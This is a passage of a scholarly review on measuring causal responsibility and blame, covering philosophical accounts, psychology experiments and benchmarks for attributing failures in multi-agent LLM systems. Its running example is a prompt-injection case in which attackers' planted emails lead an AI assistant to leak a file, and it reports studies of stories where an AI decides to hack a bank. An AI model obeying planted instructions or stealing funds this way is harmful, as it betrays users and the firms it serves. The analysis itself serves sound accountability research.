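Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs answer that each assassin contributes more causally in the first case, where one bullet was sufficient. The moral comparison remains difficult because either assassin in the second case could have saved the victim by not shooting, while those in the first case could not. The assassins in the second case deserve extra blame for failing to do so. Other things are therefore not equal, and Proportionality doesn't determine who is more responsible overall.

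On this view, responsibility depends partly on whether an act was necessary for the outcome, but not on how close it came to being necessary. Adding a third assassin to the first case makes each shot further from being necessary, but Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs don't think it makes anyone less responsible. They also think that an assassin who could have stopped the other from shooting is more responsible than one who could not, even though the shot is no closer to being necessary.

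For the leaked file, this suggests asking what each party could have prevented. The administrator could not have stopped the leak just by closing the link. An administrator who also had the authority to switch off the assistant could have prevented the leak, and would have more to answer for. The link's degree of responsibility would be 1/2 in both cases.

### Is there anything for the degrees to measure?

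Demirtas replies to Sartorio that conflicting criteria are common in philosophy. Utilitarianism and Kant's Categorical Imperative sometimes disagree about whether an action is right, but hardly anyone concludes that moral rightness is an illusion. Theories of causation also disagree about whether something is a cause at all. Energy-transfer theories usually exclude omissions, while counterfactual theories usually include them.

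Demirtas also separates degrees of causation from Proportionality. Suppose it takes ten teenagers to push a boulder off a trapped climber, and one of them is slightly stronger than the others. The strongest teenager might be more of a cause of the rescue, but it seems wrong to praise that teenager more when everyone pushed as hard as they could. Demirtas points out that this is at most a reason to give up Proportionality, because we can still believe that causation comes in degrees.

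Demirtas argues for such degrees on the grounds that much ordinary, scientific and legal thinking relies on them. For example, people ask whether bad roads or bad driving contribute more to accidents, and they use the answer to decide what to fix.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*. They accept that it is reasonable to hold some people more responsible than others, but they don't think this requires degrees of causation. In one of their examples, two people each release ten litres of toxic liquid near a lake. All of the first person's liquid ends up in the water, while all but a drop of the second person's evaporates. We could say the first person was more of a cause of the pollution, but we could equally say the first person caused more pollution.

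The same strategy works when the outcome has no amount. If one killer was more responsible for a death because that killer's action was closer to being necessary, we can just say that the action was closer to being necessary. Baron and colleagues call this "cutting out the middleman". An investigator of the leak could report that closing the link would have helped only if one other condition had also changed, which is more informative for the company than "1/2" alone.

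They then argue that we are better off without the intermediate notion of a degree of causation. Their own paper might have had one author who supplied the central idea, another who put in the most hours and a third who wrote most of the words. Each fact matters for something, such as who deserves thanks or who should do the revisions. Calling one of these facts "the degree of causation" would wrongly suggest that it mattered most.

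According to Kaiserman, people who call one thing "more of a cause" may be measuring any of several different things, and without a particular use in mind, "none of these measures is any 'better' than the others". Baron and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why all of these things should count as degrees of *causation*.

Nor do they think we can combine the measures into one overall ranking. They appeal to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 about combining voters' preferences. In their version, each measure ranks the causes as a voter would rank candidates, and the overall ranking has to meet four conditions:

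- It can handle any combination of individual rankings.
- If every measure ranks one cause above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two causes depends only on how the measures rate those two, and not on any third cause.
- No single measure always determines the result.

Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more things can meet all four conditions. Baron and colleagues conclude that there is no overall degree of causation to guide judgments of responsibility.

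However, the theorem applies when we have only the rankings, or scores on scales that we cannot compare. If a point of necessity always equalled a fixed number of points of sufficiency, we could add the scores, and the result would meet all four conditions. But somebody would have to choose that number, and Sartorio's point was that the cases give us no basis for choosing it.

Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, in *Degrees of Token Causality*, a paper for the Philosophy of Science Association's 2026 meeting, argue that degrees of causation can be useful even if there is no single correct way to measure them. Scientists often have too many causes to consider. One map of the influences on obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links, and a full list would not help anyone decide where to start. Similarly, a person with diabetes who wants to avoid another episode of low blood sugar needs to know whether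 exercise, insulin or breakfast contributed most to the last one. Different measures might reflect each factor's effect on the episode's likelihood, timing or severity, and the person can choose whichever matters for the decision.

Illari and colleagues nevertheless agree with Sartorio and with Baron and colleagues that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility. Demirtas also leaves room for rejecting Proportionality. Someone can therefore use degrees of causation to decide what to repair in an AI system without accepting that they measure how morally responsible the developer or the administrator is.

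### How people spread responsibility within a group

Psychologists have tested whether people's judgments follow the Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) reviews two earlier studies and reports a new experiment.

In the earliest study, from 2010, participants in teams of four estimated the number of triangles in a complicated figure. Some teams won if at least one player was exactly right, and others won only if every player was within two of the correct number. Participants then rated each player's responsibility for the result from 0 to 10. When more players succeeded than the team needed, each player got less credit the more teammates' results would have had to change for that player's own result to decide the outcome. Blame for losses followed the same pattern.

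People would also answer this way if they were dividing a fixed amount of blame, so a 2012 study separated the two explanations. A team won if players C and D both succeeded and at least one of A and B did too. Participants judged how much to blame A for a loss. In one version only B had succeeded, and in another only C had. Three players failed each time, so an equal split would give A a third of the blame in both versions. But A's Chockler–Halpern degree is 1/4 if B succeeded, because B's success made A unnecessary, and 1/2 if C succeeded. Participants did blame A more when C had succeeded.

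For the 2013 experiment, Lagnado and colleagues recruited 40 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants judged contestants in a game show where each player had to click a moving dot a certain number of times before time ran out. Some teams needed every player to succeed, some needed only one, and others had mixed rules. Participants first rated how critical player A was to each team's result, knowing only the rules. They then saw who had succeeded and failed in 36 situations and rated on a slider how responsible A was for the team's result.

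A simple rule predicted the first set of ratings with a correlation of 0.97. A player has a criticality of 1 if the team cannot win without that player. If the team needs only one of several players, they share the 1 equally, so each of three such players has a criticality of 1/3.

Both criticality and the Chockler–Halpern degree affected how responsible participants thought A was. The table shows average ratings, from 0 to 100, for two sets of four situations.

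| Set | A's criticality | A's Chockler–Halpern degree | Average responsibility rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same criticality | 1 | 1/3 | 48 |
| | 1 | 1/2 | 58 |
| | 1 | 1 | 82 |
| | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Different criticality | 1/2 | 1/3 | 31 |
| | 1 | 1/3 | 54 |
| | 1/3 | 1/2 | 25 |
| | 1 | 1/2 | 66 |

Criticality sometimes outweighed the degree. When all four players failed, A's degree was 1 if the team needed only one success, because A could have won the game alone, and 1/4 if the team needed everyone to succeed. Participants still held A more responsible when everyone had to succeed.

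Lagnado and colleagues therefore combined the two in one formula:

responsibility = a + w × criticality + (1 − w) × Chockler–Halpern degree,

where a is a constant and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with the ratings, compared with 0.77 for the Chockler–Halpern degree alone and 0.67 for criticality alone. However, the correlation was almost as high, at 0.89, when they replaced the degree with a simple but-for test. The experiment is thus much better evidence that criticality matters than that people count the changes needed to make a player decisive.

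Criticality could also explain why people feel less responsible for failing to help a stranger when other bystanders are present. If any one bystander could have stopped an attack and nobody did, each bystander's failure is a but-for cause of the harm and has a degree of responsibility of 1, however many bystanders there were. But each was less critical beforehand than a lone bystander would have been, because others could have helped.

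Participants also blamed some decisive players more than others. In one comparison, A's failure was a but-for cause of the loss in both cases. A's average blame rating was 84 when one change to another player's result would have made A's failure irrelevant, and 95 when it would have taken three such changes. This fits Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs's requirement that necessary causes not all get the same value automatically.

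Other results conflict with their requirement that extra causes not reduce anyone's contribution. In later experiments that Illari and colleagues describe, participants judged teams in quizzes and cooking contests. When a cooking team needed only one high score, participants gave a successful cook a lower causal rating if two teammates had also scored highly. A 2022 study by the psychologist Kevin O'Neill and colleagues found the same pattern for businesses that dumped waste, with each cause seeming less causal as the number of causes grew.

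These findings don't refute Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs, who propose how people should think about contribution. Also, nobody did anything wrong in the team games, and people might judge real polluters differently.

Baron and colleagues doubt that such ratings show belief in degrees of causation. They suggest that a participant who chooses the middle of the scale might be unsure whether something was a cause, and they cite O'Neill's study as evidence. Illari and colleagues reply that some participants in that study were unsure, but others were completely confident that a business was a weak cause.

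People also take into account how likely each cause was beforehand. If a player must both roll a six and toss heads to win a prize, people rate the six as more of a cause than the heads. When either of two events would have been enough and both happen, they rate the more likely one as more of a cause. The Chockler–Halpern degree and the criticality rule both leave these probabilities out.

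## When is a cause also to blame?

In the leaked-file example, the attackers behaved worst, since they were trying to steal the file. Yet the Chockler–Halpern degree, the yes-or-no Shapley value and Braham and van Hees's weak count all rank each of the attackers' emails last in responsibility.

Each email scores low because it depended on the assistant's weakness and because two other emails would have had the same effect. Neither fact excuses the person who sent it. To judge blame, we also need to know what each person believed or should have believed, what else they could have done, and what they were trying to achieve.

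### Degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern add beliefs. People who are about to act may be unsure of the facts, or of how the world works. Their degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should expect their action to have, given that uncertainty:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(s) × dr(s).

Here s ranges over the situations the agent considered possible before acting, each consisting of a structural model and its background facts. Pr(s) is the probability the agent assigned to s, and dr(s) is the action's degree of responsibility for the outcome in s.

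Suppose ten excellent marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds a live bullet, the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. But each of them thought there was a 1/10 chance of having the live bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

Someone can be fully responsible for an outcome but not at all to blame for it, or the reverse. If the marksman with the live bullet was wrongly certain of having a blank, his degree of responsibility is 1 and his degree of blame is 0. These values are reversed for a marksman who was wrongly certain of having the live bullet.

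This solves part of the puzzle about the emails. An attacker who was sure that the assistant obeyed emails and knew of no other route to the file expected the leak to depend entirely on the planted email. That attacker's degree of blame is 1, even though the email's degree of responsibility is 1/4. But an attacker who knew about the link and the other two emails has a degree of blame of only 1/4. Three attackers who planned the theft together would therefore be less to blame than three who didn't know about each other, which seems wrong.

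### Actual beliefs and reasonable beliefs

Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The patient has high blood pressure and dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if it is based on what the doctor believed. But a lawyer might argue that the danger was well documented, so the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high if it is based on what the doctor would then have believed.

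We could also use what the doctor believes after the death, when the drug seems a more likely cause. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have used all three sets of beliefs.

The administrator's degree of blame also depends on whether actual or reasonable beliefs are used. Suppose the administrator thought the public link had expired. Judged by that belief, the degree of blame is 0. If a routine check would have shown that the link still worked, and the administrator had no reason to suspect the assistant, the degree of blame judged by reasonable beliefs is 1. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so an investigator has to argue separately for what the administrator should have checked.

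### Alternatives, costs and intentions

Degree of blame doesn't take into account how hard it would have been to act differently. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper written with the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, introduces a measure that does. It compares what the agent did, a, with an alternative, a′:

blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N.

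δ is how much more likely the harm was under a than under a′, or 0 if it was no more likely. The extra cost is 0 if a′ would have been cheaper. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less costs matter. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative.

Suppose the assistant's developer believed a filter would cut the chance of a leak from 0.30 to 0.05, so δ is 0.25. If the filter would have cost 20 more than doing nothing and N is 100, the developer's blameworthiness is 0.25 × 80/100 = 0.20.

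Costs can include effort, emotional strain and danger. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective and depends on the situation.

They handle beliefs as Chockler and Halpern do, and let us replace the agent's own probabilities with more reasonable ones. A drunk driver may sincerely have believed that driving was safe, but we wouldn't want to use that belief to judge how blameworthy the driver is for running someone over.

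Under this definition, blameworthiness does not depend on intention. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for the one death, even if they meant to save the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intention separately. Roughly, people intend to affect an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action made no difference to it.

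In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would have planted it even if it could not have harmed Sibella, so he didn't intend to kill her. The rough test fails if he wanted both of them dead, because he would have planted the bomb to kill either one, even if it could not have killed the other. The full definition handles this by considering the two deaths together, since Louis would not have planted the bomb if it could have killed neither of them.

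This test distinguishes the attackers from the administrator. The attackers would not have planted the emails if the emails had no chance of getting the file out. The administrator presumably wanted colleagues to have the file, and would have shared the link even if outsiders could not have used it.

### What a group could have done

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) show in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* that judging people one at a time can leave nobody to blame. In their example, a hundred fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, so each overfishes, and the fish die. Each thought holding back would make little difference, so each has a blameworthiness close to 0. We can't dismiss their beliefs as unreasonable, because they turned out to be true.

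Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the blameworthiness of the group. They ask how much the fishermen could have reduced the chance of the harm by acting together, then lower the blame to account for the cost of doing so, including the cost of coordinating. The group would have hardly any blame if no two fishermen spoke the same language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished.

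They then divide the group's blameworthiness among its members with the Shapley value. If the hundred fishermen were all alike and had a group blameworthiness of 1, each would get 1/100.

Their worked example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no, and the bill fails. One of the five had believed that:

- each of the other six had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes;
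- every member who joined a campaign of persuasion would raise each colleague's chance by 5 percentage points, at a cost of 100;
- changing her own vote would cost her 2,000.

A campaign by all seven would have raised the bill's chance of passing by about 0.453. After the discount for cost, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390, and this member's share is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500, her share would have been 0.120.

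If each campaigner could instead raise the chances by only 3 points, the group's blameworthiness would fall to 0.317 because it could have done less. But hers would rise slightly, to 0.079, because her own vote can matter more when persuasion is less effective.

Dividing the blame this way is open to the "pie fallacy" objection. If the lake had two hundred fishermen who could all have coordinated just as easily, each would get half as much blame for doing the same thing. Friedenberg and Halpern also mention the philosopher David Cooper, who in 1968 compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a definite amount each adds. On that view, the members' blame need not add up to the group's.

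### Causing harm and making it more likely

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, resist the idea that a group can be responsible for something when none of its members is. In the version of their rule that Beckers sets out, an agent is responsible for an outcome if two conditions hold:

- The agent's action was a NESS cause of the outcome.
- The agent believed that some other action would have had a lower chance of causing it.

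Every fisherman meets both conditions. Any ten who overfished were enough to kill the fish, and each fisherman belonged to a group of ten that would not have been enough without him. If he had held back, he could not have been a cause. So all hundred are responsible, and the number of others does not reduce anyone's responsibility.

Beckers objects that avoiding *causing* a harm isn't always the same as making it less likely. In his example, a bomb has three detonators and two switches, each controlled by a different assassin. The first detonator works if only the first switch is on, the second works if only the second switch is on, and the third works whenever the first switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first assassin will turn on the first switch.

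| Second assassin's choice | Chance that the bomb explodes | Chance that this choice causes the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the second switch on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leave the second switch off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the second row, if the first switch is on, leaving the second one off allows the first detonator to work. Leaving it off therefore counts as a cause of the explosion, even though the third detonator would have set off the bomb anyway.

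The second assassin turns the switch on, the first does not, and the bomb explodes. Under Braham and van Hees's rule, the second assassin is not responsible, because they chose the action with the lower chance of causing the explosion. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gives a blameworthiness of 0.4, because the choice raised the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. Beckers thinks the second assassin is clearly responsible, which seems right.

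But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure fails in another case. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, each certain that the other will shoot. Neither believes that holding fire would make the death less likely, so the measure gives both a blameworthiness of 0. Beckers finds it unacceptable for nobody to be responsible.

Beckers therefore combines the two approaches. An agent is responsible for an outcome if the action caused it, in the counterfactual NESS sense, and the agent believed that some alternative would have either

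- made the outcome less likely, or
- left the outcome equally likely, but made it less likely that the agent would cause it.

The second assassin in the bomb case is responsible because of the first option, and the two assassins who shoot together are responsible because of the second.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which is 0 for anyone who isn't responsible. For anyone else, we compare the action a with the best alternative, a″. This is the action that makes the outcome least likely or, if several tie, the one among them that is least likely to cause it. The degree is

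d = [P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a″)] + α × [P(a causes it) − P(a″ causes it)],

where the second bracket counts as 0 if it is negative. The weight α sets how much the chance of causing the outcome matters. In the bomb case, the second assassin's degree is 0.4. When two assassins shoot together, each certain of the other, each has a degree of α.

The formula also gives different degrees to people who do the same thing with different expectations. Suppose one assassin is known to shoot 95 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and this time both shoot. The reliable assassin expected the victim to have a 0.90 chance of surviving if he held fire, so his degree is 0.90 + α. The hesitant assassin expected a 0.05 chance, so his degree is 0.05 + α. Beckers notes that people's judgments in experiments follow the same pattern.

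Beckers doesn't say how to choose α. The degree can also exceed 1, since a lone killer who was certain of success has a degree of 1 + α.

### Blame for the planted emails

We can now apply these accounts to the leak. The table assumes that acting differently would have cost nobody anything.

| Person and beliefs | Degree of blame | Blameworthiness | Responsible under Braham and van Hees's rule? | Beckers's degree |
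|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker who thinks the email is the only route and is certain to work | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 + α |
| Attacker who knows about the link and the other emails | 1/4 | 0 | Yes | α |
| Administrator who thinks the link has expired | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Administrator, judged by what a routine check would have shown | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 + α |

The careless administrator in the last row scores the same as the attacker in the first row, and higher than the better-informed attacker on every graded measure. These numbers don't reflect that the attackers were trying to steal the file. A report on the leak therefore needs to state intentions separately.

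Group blameworthiness doesn't solve the problem either. If the three attackers knew about the link, they knew they could not have prevented the leak even by acting together, so their group blameworthiness is 0. If we instead put all five parties in one group and suppose that they knew everything and could have coordinated without effort, the group's blameworthiness is 1. The Shapley value then divides it exactly as it divided the leak, giving the administrator the largest share and each attacker the smallest.

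The two divisions match because each party has the same average in both games. The averages are equal because, if the parties agree one at a time to hold back, the party whose agreement finally makes the file safe is the one whose condition would complete the leak if we added the conditions in reverse order.

### Which conditions can apply to an AI system?

Beckers designed his conditions so they could apply to AI systems. An AI has control over an action, in his sense, if the action resulted from its program running correctly. The causal condition applies to AI systems without change. The condition about beliefs requires only that the AI have a probability for what would follow from each available action. He also suggests that designers could build AI systems that try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes.

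Beckers uses "responsible" to mean something weaker than "to blame". He holds that an agent can be to blame for an outcome only if it is responsible for it, and that blame also depends on other things, such as how bad the outcome was and what the agent would have had to give up to avoid it.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, judge an AI by the knowledge it should have had. They consider a system that makes decisions when it is confident and flags uncertain cases for a human reviewer. Suppose a decision is wrong, and the reviewer would have made the same mistake without the AI. If the AI flagged the case, they hold the reviewer responsible. If it didn't, they hold the AI responsible together with whoever designed the flagging mechanism.

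Flagging the case would have made no difference, so this rule drops the requirement that a responsible party caused the outcome. Qi and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a trustworthy AI should always consider whether asking for help might prevent a mistake. That is a good reason to fix the flagging mechanism, but it seems clearer to call the failure to flag a breach of duty than responsibility for the wrong decision. The auditing system Audita also tests for breaches of duty.

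In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that no AI system can be morally responsible, because responsibility requires the capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair. We could still use Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test to check whether an AI that maximizes expected utility would have acted differently if its action had not affected the outcome. But Killoran and Park hold that the ability to reason and plan is not the same as human agency.

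We can therefore sensibly ask what an AI system caused, what alternatives it had and what probabilities it assigned to their results. Questions about who deserves blame, has an excuse or ought to make amends apply to people and firms. If someone says that the assistant "should have known" not to obey a stranger's email, the useful question is what its developer should have trained it to do or tested before release. According to Killoran and Park, courts similarly ask which people made which decisions and what obligations they had, for example under negligence or product liability law.

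### How people blame an AI, its user and its developer

Most people nevertheless blame AI systems. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments with participants from the UK and the US, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. All participants read a story about the theft of millions of dollars from accounts at a fictional bank, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the losses and how much it was to blame.

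The table shows the average ratings from the first, second and fourth experiments.

| Story | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Cause: developer | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Blame: developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money; AI decides to hack the bank (first experiment) | 42 | 80 | – | 45 | 78 | – |
| User tells AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | – | 87 | 47 | – |
| User asks for money; AI decides to hack the bank (second experiment) | 51 | 80 | – | 50 | 74 | – |
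| AI decides to seek money and to hack the bank | 48 | 78 | – | 49 | 73 | – |
| User tells AI to hack the bank; developer had found the danger but released the AI anyway | 86 | 54 | 78 | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money; AI decides to hack the bank; developer had not tested it properly | 38 | 73 | 82 | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever chose to hack the bank. They blamed the user more when the user gave the order, even though the AI carried out the theft, and blamed the AI more when it chose the method. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference.

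The ratings for causing the losses followed the same pattern, which suggests that people don't separate causation from blame as sharply as the formal measures do. But intention may not explain the whole difference, because participants also thought the theft was more likely to have happened without the user when the user had only asked for money (41 out of 100) than when the user had ordered the hack (23).

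In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to hack the bank and the person did it, participants rated the person's blame at 87 and the AI's at 57. When the AI asked only for money and the person decided to hack the bank, the ratings were 94 and 26. When both intended the theft, participants blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an order.

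Participants gave the developer high ratings despite the developer being far removed from the theft. In the story about poor testing, they blamed the developer more than the AI that decided to hack the bank. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence against the fear that nobody will hold people responsible for what autonomous AI systems do.

They also report that mentioning the developer reduced the user's ratings, from 51 to 38 for causing the losses and from 50 to 36 for blame, but left the AI's largely unchanged. Another difference between the stories weakens this comparison. The story in the second experiment said that the user wanted money for a political campaign, and the story with the developer left that out. The first experiment's story also left it out, and its user was rated 42 for causing the losses and 45 for blame. Measured from those ratings, the user's ratings fell by 4 and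 9 points, rather than 13 and 14.

The fifth experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's blame rating was 28, compared with 70 for the language model and 79 for the tool. The user's rating was well below that in either of the earlier experiments with a single AI. If the theft needed the user's request and both components, the request's Chockler–Halpern degree would be 1 no matter how many components the story listed. People's judgments of blame, like some of the formal measures, can therefore depend on how finely the system is described.

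Killoran and Park think investigators should treat public blame of an AI as evidence about what went wrong around it. Complaints that nobody understands the system point to a lack of transparency. Complaints that it overruled people suggest someone gave it too much authority, and complaints that it did something unethical suggest its design or use broke a shared norm. Killoran and Park offer this as a proposal and don't test whether such complaints lead investigators to the right people. Carro and Lagnado's results are a reason for caution, since people blamed the user quite different amounts for the same request for money, depending on what else the story mentioned.

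## What do experiments on failed AI agents show?

Researchers who study failed AI agents usually look for a single cause. Their standard task is failure attribution, in which a person or a program reads the log of a failed run and names the one agent and one step responsible. Developers can then use the answer to decide where to start fixing the system. Most of the logs come from multi-agent systems, where several language-model agents take turns on a job. One might plan, another browse the web and a third check the answer.

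### Naming one agent and one step

The best-known benchmark for this task is Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It has 184 logs of failed runs, and experts agreed on a responsible agent and a decisive step for each. The early methods gave the log to a language model and asked it to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to Du and Chen, the best of these methods identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent.

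Of the 184 logs, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents, and 126 from teams that a program assembled for each task. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy separately for the two groups. The table compares the paper's method, EMFA, with guessing, with giving a model the whole log at once, and with CHIEF, which previously had the highest step accuracy.

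| Method | Hand-built teams: agent | Hand-built teams: step | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log to a model | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

On the assembled teams, asking a model to identify the step at fault was less accurate than guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *DCFA* that step accuracy on Who&When fell from around 15 per cent for logs of ten steps to almost zero for logs of nearly a hundred.

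EMFA starts from the point where the failure became visible and traces the information used there back to the steps that produced it. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating something that doesn't work. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges which one, if corrected, would have prevented the failure. Over all 184 logs, EMFA identified the right agent about 69 per cent of the time and the right step about 45 per cent of the time. Liao and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Three newer open-weight models did worse at identifying steps, but Liao and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026, so the figures may understate what is now possible.

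Some of the difficulty comes from incomplete logs. Who&When records each agent's outputs but not all of its inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judge that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 per cent of its cases. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with complete inputs and a way to re-run each system. Their log-searching agent found the right step in 17 per cent of runs when given only the outputs, 30 per cent when given the full record, and 33 per cent when it could also re-run the suspect steps.

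### The earliest step that would have saved the run

A log can contain several steps whose correction would have saved the run, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. Who&When and most of the methods tested on it break the tie by taking the earliest:

decisive step = min { i : the run succeeds if step i is corrected and the later steps follow from the correction }.

Suppose a planner writes down the wrong year at step 3, a researcher searches for that year at step 5, and a checker approves the result at step 8 without comparing it with the question. Correcting any one of these steps would have made the run succeed, so each is a but-for cause with a Chockler–Halpern degree of 1. The convention selects the planner's step.

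Other researchers would select the checker's step. In TraceElephant, the decisive step is the first point at which failure became inevitable. The run could still have recovered from the planner's mistake until the checker missed it, so the decisive step is the missed check. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, selects the latest step at which redoing the decision could still have rescued the run, which is also step 8. An attribution method's answer about this run could therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on another.

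The earliest-step convention assumes that correcting some single step would have prevented the failure. In the leaked-file example, no single correction would have stopped the leak, so there is no earliest such step. For these cases, Wang and colleagues instead name the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. That doesn't help with the leak either, because no correction reduces it on its own.

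The convention also needs a limit on what counts as a correction. If the first agent had happened to write down the right answer, almost any run would have succeeded, but nobody would call its failure to do that the decisive error. Annotators have to consider only the steps they think were mistakes, and that judgment depends on their views about what the agent should have done.

Finally, the experts who labelled Who&When had to judge what would have happened after the correction, and EMFA likewise has a model predict this instead of re-running the system. A step accuracy of 50 per cent is therefore a rate of agreement with the experts' predictions, which may be wrong.

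There is still a practical reason to keep the convention. Later mistakes often repeat an earlier one, so a developer who fixes the first may not need to fix the rest. But fixing the checker might be better, because a working checker would also catch the planner's future mistakes.

### When experts disagree about the step

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark that allows more than one step to be decisive. The team collected 289 logs and hired three experts, each with at least five years of relevant experience. The experts worked separately and could flag as many steps as they liked. For each flagged step, they wrote why it contributed to the failure and what the agent should ideally have done. The work took about 346 hours.

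Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three experts flagged only 16.2 per cent, exactly two flagged 27.8 per cent, and just one flagged 56.1 per cent. So when one expert flagged a step, the chance that a given colleague had also flagged it was about 48 per cent.

Agreement on TraceElephant was higher. Chen and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Before the annotators discussed their answers, alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Chen and colleagues say they divided the runs evenly among three annotators, but agreement can only be measured on runs that at least two people labeled, so it is unclear how many runs these figures cover.

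The two results are compatible. TraceElephant's annotators saw the complete inputs and had to name exactly one step, using a written rule to choose it. MP-Bench's experts had no such rule, and In and colleagues deliberately gave them no guidance on what a correct run would look like. A shared rule makes people agree more often whether or not the failure has a single cause.

The experts must have disagreed on MP-Bench at least partly because they differed about what counts as a mistake or how much a mistake has to matter, or because some of them missed mistakes. Several causes alone would not have made them disagree, because they could flag every cause they saw. If a run had three decisive mistakes and all three experts recognized them, each would have flagged all three. Their disagreement therefore doesn't prove that the failures had several causes.

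The main example in the paper supports the first of these explanations. One analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web before writing any code, and so blames the decision to start with code. Another thinks starting with code was acceptable and blames a later step. They could agree about what would have happened under each alternative and still disagree about which step was wrong.

Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by re-running the logs with each expert's ideal action substituted in turn and checking whether the run then succeeds. If different experts' corrections each work, the failure had several but-for causes. If only one works, the other experts were mistaken about the cause, though the steps they flagged may still have been bad practice. In and colleagues did not run this test.

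They instead rank the steps in each log by how many experts flagged them, and suggest that developers start with those that every expert flagged. That is reasonable when nothing else is known, but it favours mistakes that are easy to see, and fixing those may not be enough to prevent the failure.

Language models reproduced this ranking fairly well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, sampled three times per log, scored 0.44 for hand-built teams and 0.79 for assembled ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A random ranking scored 0.13 and 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that models only seemed poor at failure attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. That may be part of the reason, but a ranking score gives partial credit and Who&When's accuracy does not, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gap is due to the single-answer requirement.

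### Changing one step at a time

A more direct approach is to change a step and run the agent again. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) does this for each step of a failed run. A language model proposes three small corrections to the step, and the system works out what would have followed from each. The step's causal responsibility score is 1 if at least one correction leads to success and 0 otherwise.

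CausalFlow found a correction that worked for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7 per cent) on mathematics, programming and web-search tasks. In most of the repaired runs, only one or two steps had a score of 1. This is good evidence that many agent failures can be fixed in one place.

The figure warrants some caution. The system could execute the corrected programs, but for the web-search tasks a language model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two web-search benchmarks and confirmed 91 per cent on one and 86 per cent on the other. The model that proposed corrections was also given the right answer for reference and told not to use it directly. On the harder search benchmark, the repair rate was 21.9 per cent with the answer and 21 percentage points lower without it.

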